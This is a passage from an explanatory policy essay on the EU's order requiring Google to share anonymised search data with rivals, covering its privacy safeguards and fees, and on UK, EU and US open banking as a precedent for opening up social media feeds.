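| track parcel 7QX4410B | 1 | 1 | Removed | Removed |

The second rule has a higher number but keeps far more of the data. It still removes some harmless queries, such as those with unusual typos, which a rival could have used to improve its spelling suggestions.

### What the Commission ordered

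The Commission opened specification proceedings on 27 January 2026. In this procedure it spells out how a company must comply with the DMA, without deciding whether the company has broken the law. It published a draft in April and adopted the binding decision on 16 July. Under the decision, Google has to prepare the data in five steps, which Desfontaines explains in simplified form:

1. Google removes account names, exact times and other identifying details, so that a recipient can't piece together one person's search history.
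2. It deletes every search containing a word, name, address or number that fewer than 50 people searched for in the past year.
3. It deletes queries longer than 95% of those in the same language. For English, the limit is somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
4. It replaces the user's location with a region, normally of 150,000 to 800,000 people, and the device with "desktop", "mobile" or "tablet". If fewer than 1,000 signed-in users share the same region, device type and language, it gives only the country. If there are still too few, it deletes the search.
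5. It links up to three searches in a row if the user was refining a query.

The fifth step restores some of what the first removes. "Grand prix" followed by "grand prix attack" would qualify, because the second query contains the first. Google will give the time spent on each page as a range. The shortest range in the April draft was 0 to 10 seconds, so a rival could still see that Desfontaines spent longer on the Reddit thread than on the chess.com page.

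| | Google's first offer | The 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Test for rare queries | 30 signed-in users typed the same text | 50 people searched for each word or name |
| Location | Country | Usually a region |
| Time spent on a page | Not included | Given as a range |
| Age of the data | 4.5 months on average | May be as little as seven days |
| Maximum period of access | Three years | Five years |
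| AI chatbots | Excluded | Eligible if they search the web |

The length rule removes about one search in 20 by design. The share that the word rule removes depends on how many searches contain a rare word or an unusual typing error.

Chatbot companies can use the data to find and rank web pages, but not to train general-purpose AI models. ChatGPT had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU by August 2026, so OpenAI could become one of the largest beneficiaries of the rule, which many people associate with small search engines.

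An applicant must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. It must also have run a search engine there for two years or, if it is newer, have raised more than €50 million. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* objects that this shuts out newcomers with excellent technology but little money. That is a real drawback, but without such a test anyone could set up a fake search engine to get the data.

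Google can charge for the extra costs of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. It can ask for more in exceptional cases, for example from a company big enough to be a gatekeeper itself, but never from small and medium-sized companies. Recipients share the recurring common costs equally. If these came to €10 million a year and five companies took part, each would pay €2 million. That would be a small expense for OpenAI, but a search engine with 50,000 users would pay €40 per user a year, more than the imaginary ranking company earned in a year from a $3 monthly subscription.

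Google set 16 November 2026 as the date from which eligible companies could get a free sample of 1,000 rows and two larger samples for a fee. It must start sharing the full data in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

### Pooled data instead of user choice

Data portability helps a rival only when a user asks for a transfer, and just thousands of people have used the EU's portability tools. Article 6(11) doesn't require users to do anything, so a rival search engine can learn from the Google searches of people who have never heard of it.

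| | Transfer at a user's request | Pooled search data |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Each user | Google and the rival |
| What the rival gets | One person's history in detail | Single searches or short chains from many people |
| What it improves most | Recommendations for that person | Results for everybody |
| Main privacy protection | The user's permission | Anonymisation, contracts and audits |

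The two kinds of data complement each other. Noor's TikTok export could show a new video app that she likes bicycles, but not which of the app's thousand bicycle videos are good. Pooled data show which videos are good, though they reveal nothing about Noor. Sharing pooled data also gives her no say in how Google ranks its own results, so she benefits only if she switches to a rival or competition makes Google improve.

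This approach suits search better than social media. A rival can collect most web pages for itself, whereas TikTok's videos are on TikTok's servers. People also don't need their friends to use the same search engine, so a rival that matched Google's results would not face the network effect that protects Facebook. Article 6(11) applies only to search engines, and a similar rule for video or social feeds would also have to give rivals access to the posts.

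### Could someone still find you in the data?

Mitch Stoltz of EFF told Dataconomy that people type things into search engines that they wouldn't tell a partner or a doctor. Mehta gave the example of someone in a small town who searches for a rare illness. The place and the illness could identify that person even without a name.

The European rules deal with this example fairly well. If fewer than 50 people had searched for the illness in a year, Google would delete the search. Otherwise, the record would normally show the user's location only as a region with at least 150,000 inhabitants. According to the lower of two published figures, about 95% of users are in groups of at least 25,000 people with the same region, device type and language.

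Unusual combinations of common words are a bigger problem. Thousands of people have used each word in the query "can a vet with epilepsy adopt twins", so it passes the test, but a colleague might guess who typed it. Wolters Kluwer points out that the final rules don't solve this problem.

But the colleague would not learn much more, because Google has to split each user's history into single searches or chains of at most three, whereas Netflix's dataset kept each subscriber's ratings together. The colleague would see which results the vet clicked on after searching about adoption, but not what the vet had searched for the previous evening.

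The DMA's anonymisation rule also protects only the person who searches. When Alice looks up Bob, Google has to hide Alice's identity but can leave Bob's name in the data if enough people have searched for it. Talus (2026), writing as chair of the European Data Protection Board, stressed that the GDPR still applies to such data. She also warned that the method might not be enough to anonymise data in other cases, so a regulator shouldn't simply copy it for social media.

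Google has publicly criticized the method. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, argued that it would expose Europeans' private searches to companies they didn't know. A Google scientist, Sergei Vassilvitskii, told the Commission that his team had re-identified users in under two hours.

Desfontaines replies that Google tested the April draft, used more resources than a recipient realistically would, ignored the contracts and audits, and mostly didn't check whether its matches were right. He helped design the system and has an interest in defending it, but he also knows the subject well and once led the anonymisation consulting team at Google. The two sides also used different standards. Google looked for the worst cases, while the Commission's team asked whether an attacker could find a chosen person, identify the user behind a random record, or identify many users by fairly simple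 methods.

The Commission's standard makes more sense for a decision about the whole dataset, since useful data always carry some risk. But a low average risk doesn't help a person whose search about an illness is one of the exceptions. Google's tests also led the Commission to raise the minimum group from 50 users to 1,000, enlarge the regions and remove sponsored results. The Commission can change the method again if independent testers find new weaknesses.

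### Security and free-riding

Every copy of the data is another target for hackers and curious employees. Recipients must therefore keep Google's data in a separate computing environment and delete them after 13 months. They may not pass the data on, combine them with other data or try to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks their safeguards before they receive anything, again within six months and then every year. These audits are a much stricter check than the deletion certificates Facebook accepted after the Cambridge Analytica leak, though an annual audit could still miss an employee who looks up a neighbour.

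In Europe, Google itself assesses whether applicants are under sanctions or controlled by a risky foreign government. Wolters Kluwer argues that public authorities should make these judgments, because they have the necessary intelligence information and Google doesn't. The American arrangement seems better here, since Google has an interest in turning competitors away.

Google also worries about free-riding. It told the American court that a company might get the data by promising to compete and then merely repackage Google's search. The United States addresses this by requiring recipients to requalify every year. The European order forbids recipients to copy Google's results systematically, makes them wait at least seven days for data and cuts them off after five years. Google also doesn't have to share its algorithms.

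These limits don't fully answer the objection, because the price covers the cost of sharing the data but normally not the cost of collecting it. If Google tries a new kind of result, its rivals can learn from users' reactions a week later. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, platforms experimented too little for this reason when data was shared. The effect on Google is probably small for now, because it handles about 90% of European searches and so would still get most of the benefit of its own experiments.

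The objection is stronger in Europe than in the United States, because the Commission's order rests on Google's size, whereas the US court was depriving Google of gains from illegal conduct. Still, Google collected clicks to improve its own search long before it had to share them, so it has good reason to continue even if it must share them at a cost-based price.

A low price weakens Google's incentive to make the data useful. As Wolters Kluwer points out, a company that earns almost nothing from a licence, and helps a competitor by granting it, would rather grant it slowly or supply poor data. Google also runs the software that detects personal details in queries. If that software wrongly flagged ordinary words as surnames, it could delete many useful searches.

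DuckDuckGo complained in October that recipients of the search data must pass external audits, while Google reports its costs and filtering figures without one (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). The Commission will review Google's cost estimates and technical information, but it has to rely heavily on what Google submits. An outside auditor could run a sample of raw searches through Google's filters and count how many harmless ones are removed.

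## Open banking as a precedent

Since January 2018, Britain's largest banks have had to let an outside company read a customer's account if the customer asks. This system, open banking, is the clearest case of regulators separating customers' data from the company that holds it. The account stays at the bank, while a budgeting app or a lender uses the account's records. Millions of people use open banking, compared with the thousands who have used the EU's portability tools for online platforms.

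### From a competition inquiry to everyday use

Open banking began with an inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which concluded in 2016 that the big banks didn't have to work hard enough to keep their customers. Only about 3% of people changed banks in a year. In 2017 the CMA ordered the nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland to build a shared API at their own expense. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect on the day the UK system launched, and covered banks with online payment accounts throughout the EU. It opened those accounts to services that read account data and services that start payments. But PSD2 didn't prescribe a single API, so banks on the continent built theirs to several different standards.

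Open Banking Limited (2026), which runs the British standard, counted 18.81 million user connections in June 2026, up from 12.1 million at the end of 2024 (Joachim, *Open banking in 2025*). In January, 145 companies were using the system (TechRepublic, *UK Open Banking Celebrates 8th Anniversary With 16M Users*, 2026). Connections overstate the number of people, because someone who uses three companies' services is counted three times (The Payments Association, *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026*). The UK has about 55 million adults, so at most about a third use open banking.

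Outside companies made 2.81 billion API calls that June, about 149 per connection, or five a day. Few people check their budget that often, so most of these calls probably come from apps updating in the background. Customers also made 40 million payments, including 7.7 million automatic transfers between their own accounts.

*2 Billion API calls and 15 Million users* (Joachim, 2025) describes open banking as part of everyday life for millions of people, "whether they realise it or not". It is odd to celebrate that people may not realise they are using a system that depends on their consent, especially as the consent process is fairly elaborate.

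### How a customer lets an app in

Suppose Ruth wants a budgeting app to read her current account:

1. Before it approaches any customers, the company behind the app registers with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. It must have insurance and adequate security. It then gets a digital certificate that proves its identity to banks.
2. The app tells Ruth which data it wants and why, and she agrees.
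3. The app sends her to her own bank's app or website, where she logs in as usual. The budgeting company never sees her password.
4. The bank checks the company's certificate. Ruth picks the accounts to share, and the bank gives the app a token, a digital key that works only for those accounts and the data she agreed to.
5. The app uses the token to request balances and transactions in a standard format. It can do this whenever Ruth asks for an update, and normally up to four times a day when she doesn't.
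6. At least every 90 days, the app asks Ruth whether she still agrees. If she doesn't answer, it must stop collecting data.
7. Ruth can also end the connection at any time, in the app or at her bank. Data the app has already collected are a separate matter, and she may have to ask the company to delete them.

Until 2022, Ruth would have had to log in at her bank again every 90 days, and an app could lose customers who didn't get round to it. The FCA replaced this requirement with the lighter check in step 6. Frequent renewal protects people who have forgotten about an app, but it also cuts off some who still want it. The EU later extended its own login interval to 180 days.

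### New lenders, and a price for privacy

*Customer data access and fintech entry* (Babina, Bahaj and colleagues, 2024) is the most useful study of open banking's effects. It starts by comparing 168 countries, 49 of which had open banking policies, according to Columbia Business School. Investment in fintechs, companies that offer financial services through new technology, rose after countries adopted these policies. However, countries where consumers trusted fintechs were more likely to adopt the policies, and that trust may also attract investors, so it is hard to say how much of the increase open banking caused.

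The researchers' data on British consumers and businesses offer more direct evidence of the mechanism. Consumers used open banking to get financial advice and credit, and small and medium-sized businesses formed new relationships with fintech lenders. A business's own bank can see its sales and bills every day, while a rival lender used to have much less information. Open banking lets the business share its records with the rival.

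Babina and colleagues also built a model of who gains. When customers use their data to get advice, they all benefit from better products and more competition. Credit is more complicated, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people each borrow £1,000 for a year. Ninety are safe and have a 2% chance of defaulting, while ten are risky and have a 20% chance. Someone who defaults repays nothing, and lenders charge just enough to break even:

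interest = chance of default ÷ (1 − chance of default)

If lenders can't tell borrowers apart, the average chance of default is 3.8% and everyone pays about £40. If 80 of the safe borrowers then share their bank data, those 80 pay only £20. The other ten safe borrowers refuse because they value their privacy, and all ten risky borrowers refuse too. Lenders can't distinguish between these 20 people, whose average chance of default is 11%, so each of them pays £124. The ten safe borrowers who refused now pay about three times as much as before.

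This problem should be smaller for feeds. People who withhold their history from a ranking algorithm get worse recommendations at first, but nobody infers from their withholding it that they are a bad risk.

### Most people kept their bank

Ruth's budgeting app doesn't require her to change banks, and most users of such apps probably haven't. Britain has a separate Current Account Switch Service, which moves a customer's regular payments to a new bank. It has handled about a million switches in a typical year, both before and after open banking began. Open banking added 4.4 million connections in 2025.

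The CMA wanted banks to compete harder for customers. Open banking may help indirectly, because a bank has to respond if its customers can easily get a better loan elsewhere. App-based banks such as Monzo have also won millions of customers, but mainly by offering good accounts of their own, and many customers kept their old account too.

So outside services can thrive while customers stay where they are. That is encouraging for people who mainly want a choice of rankers, but much less so for people who want Facebook to have fewer users.

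### Why it worked

The CMA told the nine banks to open up and made them pay for an independent body, now Open Banking Limited, to write the technical standard and keep a directory of approved companies. The body also publishes figures on how well the banks' APIs perform, so a bank can't quietly let its interface become slow and unreliable. Utah's law, by contrast, lets the state approve protocols for social networks but provides no money to develop them.

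The FCA decides which companies may ask for data. A bank can refuse access if it has good evidence of fraud, but it can't turn away a licensed company for being a competitor. Platforms that vet their own rivals have no such limit. Getting a licence takes time and money, though, and requiring one would exclude many hobbyists. Bluesky's For You feed, which one volunteer runs from home, might never have started under such a system.

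Liability rules determine who has to repay a customer if money goes missing. If someone takes money from Ruth's account through a payment app without her permission, her bank normally has to refund her by the end of the next working day. She doesn't have to work out whether the bank or the payment company made the mistake. If the payment company was at fault, the bank can then recover the money from it, which is partly why such companies need insurance.

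Open banking's refund rules work best for stolen money, because the amount is easy to agree on. If a budgeting app leaks the fact that a customer pays a fertility clinic, she can complain under data protection law, but no refund will undo the harm. Leaks from a third-party recommendation service would mostly expose private information in this way, rather than lose users money.

### The American dispute over fees

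Open banking became common in the United States before any rule required it. By 2024, at least 100 million Americans had let outside companies access their financial data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025). Many had given an app their banking password so that it could log in as them and copy what was on the screen, a practice known as screen scraping. Screen scraping is risky, but it gave banks a reason to offer APIs, because customers of a bank without one could still hand over their passwords.

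Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) didn't issue the detailed rule until October 2024. The rule covered current accounts and credit cards, among other products, and exempted banks with less than $850 million in assets. Other banks would have to share at least 24 months of transactions and couldn't charge for access. Recipients could use the data only for the service a customer had requested, and would need new permission after a year. Banks complained, among other things, that the rule didn't create new liability rules.

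A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued on the day the rule came out. In May 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, called its own rule unlawful, but two months later it said it would rewrite it.

JPMorgan Chase told data aggregators, the companies that connect apps to thousands of banks, that it would start charging them for access to customer data. One reason it gave was that many of their requests relied on permissions customers had granted once, when they opened an account. Plaid, a large aggregator, agreed to pay in September 2025.

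Banks argue that secure APIs are expensive and that companies in other industries charge for them. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* reports that Akoya, a data network owned largely by financial firms, wants "data tolls" to cover the costs. Fintech groups reply that the statute already forbids such charges and that the charges would reduce competition. The costs are real, but a bank that sets its own price can use it against competitors. JPMorgan reportedly wanted to charge payment companies the highest fees, and these companies compete with its profitable card business. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the bank may have wanted to discourage payments through them.

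The effect of a fee depends heavily on how often a service needs data. At the British average of 149 requests a month for each customer, an app makes about 1,800 a year. A lender that checks an account once might make 20. The prices below are invented.

| Charge per request | Budgeting app, per customer per year | Lender, per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | $1.80 | 2 cents |
| 1 cent | $18 | 20 cents |
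| 1 cent after 500 free requests per customer | $13 | Nothing |

An outside ranker would be more like the budgeting app, because it needs new data every time a customer opens the feed. A charge of $18 would take half the subscription revenue of the hypothetical ranking company described earlier, and would far exceed the company's revenue if it relied on a share of advertising instead.

The CFPB may choose an approach like the one in the last row. It intended to allow fees after a certain number of free requests, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (June 2026). If free requests were counted per company rather than per customer, small newcomers might pay nothing.

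The CFPB sent a new open banking proposal to the White House for review in August (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026). The text doesn't seem to have come out by November. Experts expect either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the fees (Berry, *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026).

For now the 2024 rule remains on the books, but a federal court in Kentucky has barred the CFPB from enforcing it. The order binds only the CFPB, so state attorneys general might argue that they can still enforce the rule. A New York state bill would ban access fees, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but it was still in committee in June and could conflict with federal banking law.

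Europe has moved towards fees too. PSD2 lets licensed companies access payment accounts without a contract, which in practice has meant for free. In 2023, however, the European Commission proposed letting companies charge reasonable compensation for sharing other financial data, such as investment and insurance records.

### How far a feed resembles a bank account

| | Bank account | Feed |
|---|---|---|
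| Whose data the outsider needs | Mostly one customer's | The customer's, plus posts by hundreds or thousands of other people |
| Form | Date, amount, payee, balance | Text, video, follows, likes, clicks and viewing time |
| Speed | A few updates a day are usually enough | New posts and reactions whenever the user opens the app |
| Checking the result | The balance is right or wrong | People disagree about what a good feed is |
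| What the host loses | Some loans and card fees | Control of the product that brings in its advertising revenue |

The difference in the first row matters most. Ruth's bank record mentions other people, such as the friend who paid her back for dinner, but it usually reveals little about them, and a budgeting app can work without that information. A feed, however, would be empty without other people's posts. Open banking doesn't show how to solve Keller's problem of the cousin with private photos, because Ruth's consent covers nearly everything the app needs.

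Bank records are also far smaller than viewing histories. Someone who makes three transactions a day produces about 2,200 entries in the 24 months that the American rule covers. Noor, who watches TikTok for an hour a day, sees that many videos in 12 days.

One customer's record is also more useful on its own in banking than in recommendation. An app can add up Ruth's spending without knowing about anyone else's. A lender needs to know which spending patterns tend to precede a default, but it can learn this from its own earlier loans. A new ranker has no comparable record of how users reacted to this morning's posts.

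The comparison with open banking works much better for a user's own profile. A platform could let a licensed company read someone's likes, follows and viewing history through a standard API, with a login at the platform and a check every 90 days, much as Ruth's bank does. The EU's portability rules already provide the legal right, but not the shared standard or the independent licensing. The ranker would still need the posts, as with Noor's TikTok export.

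Open banking also gives customers the right to start payments through licensed apps. If Ruth authorises one to pay a bill, her bank must generally treat the instruction as if it came directly from her. Facebook, by contrast, banned the developer of Unfollow Everything, a tool that also acted on its users' instructions. A similar rule for social media would let people use such tools without anyone having to share a friend's photos.
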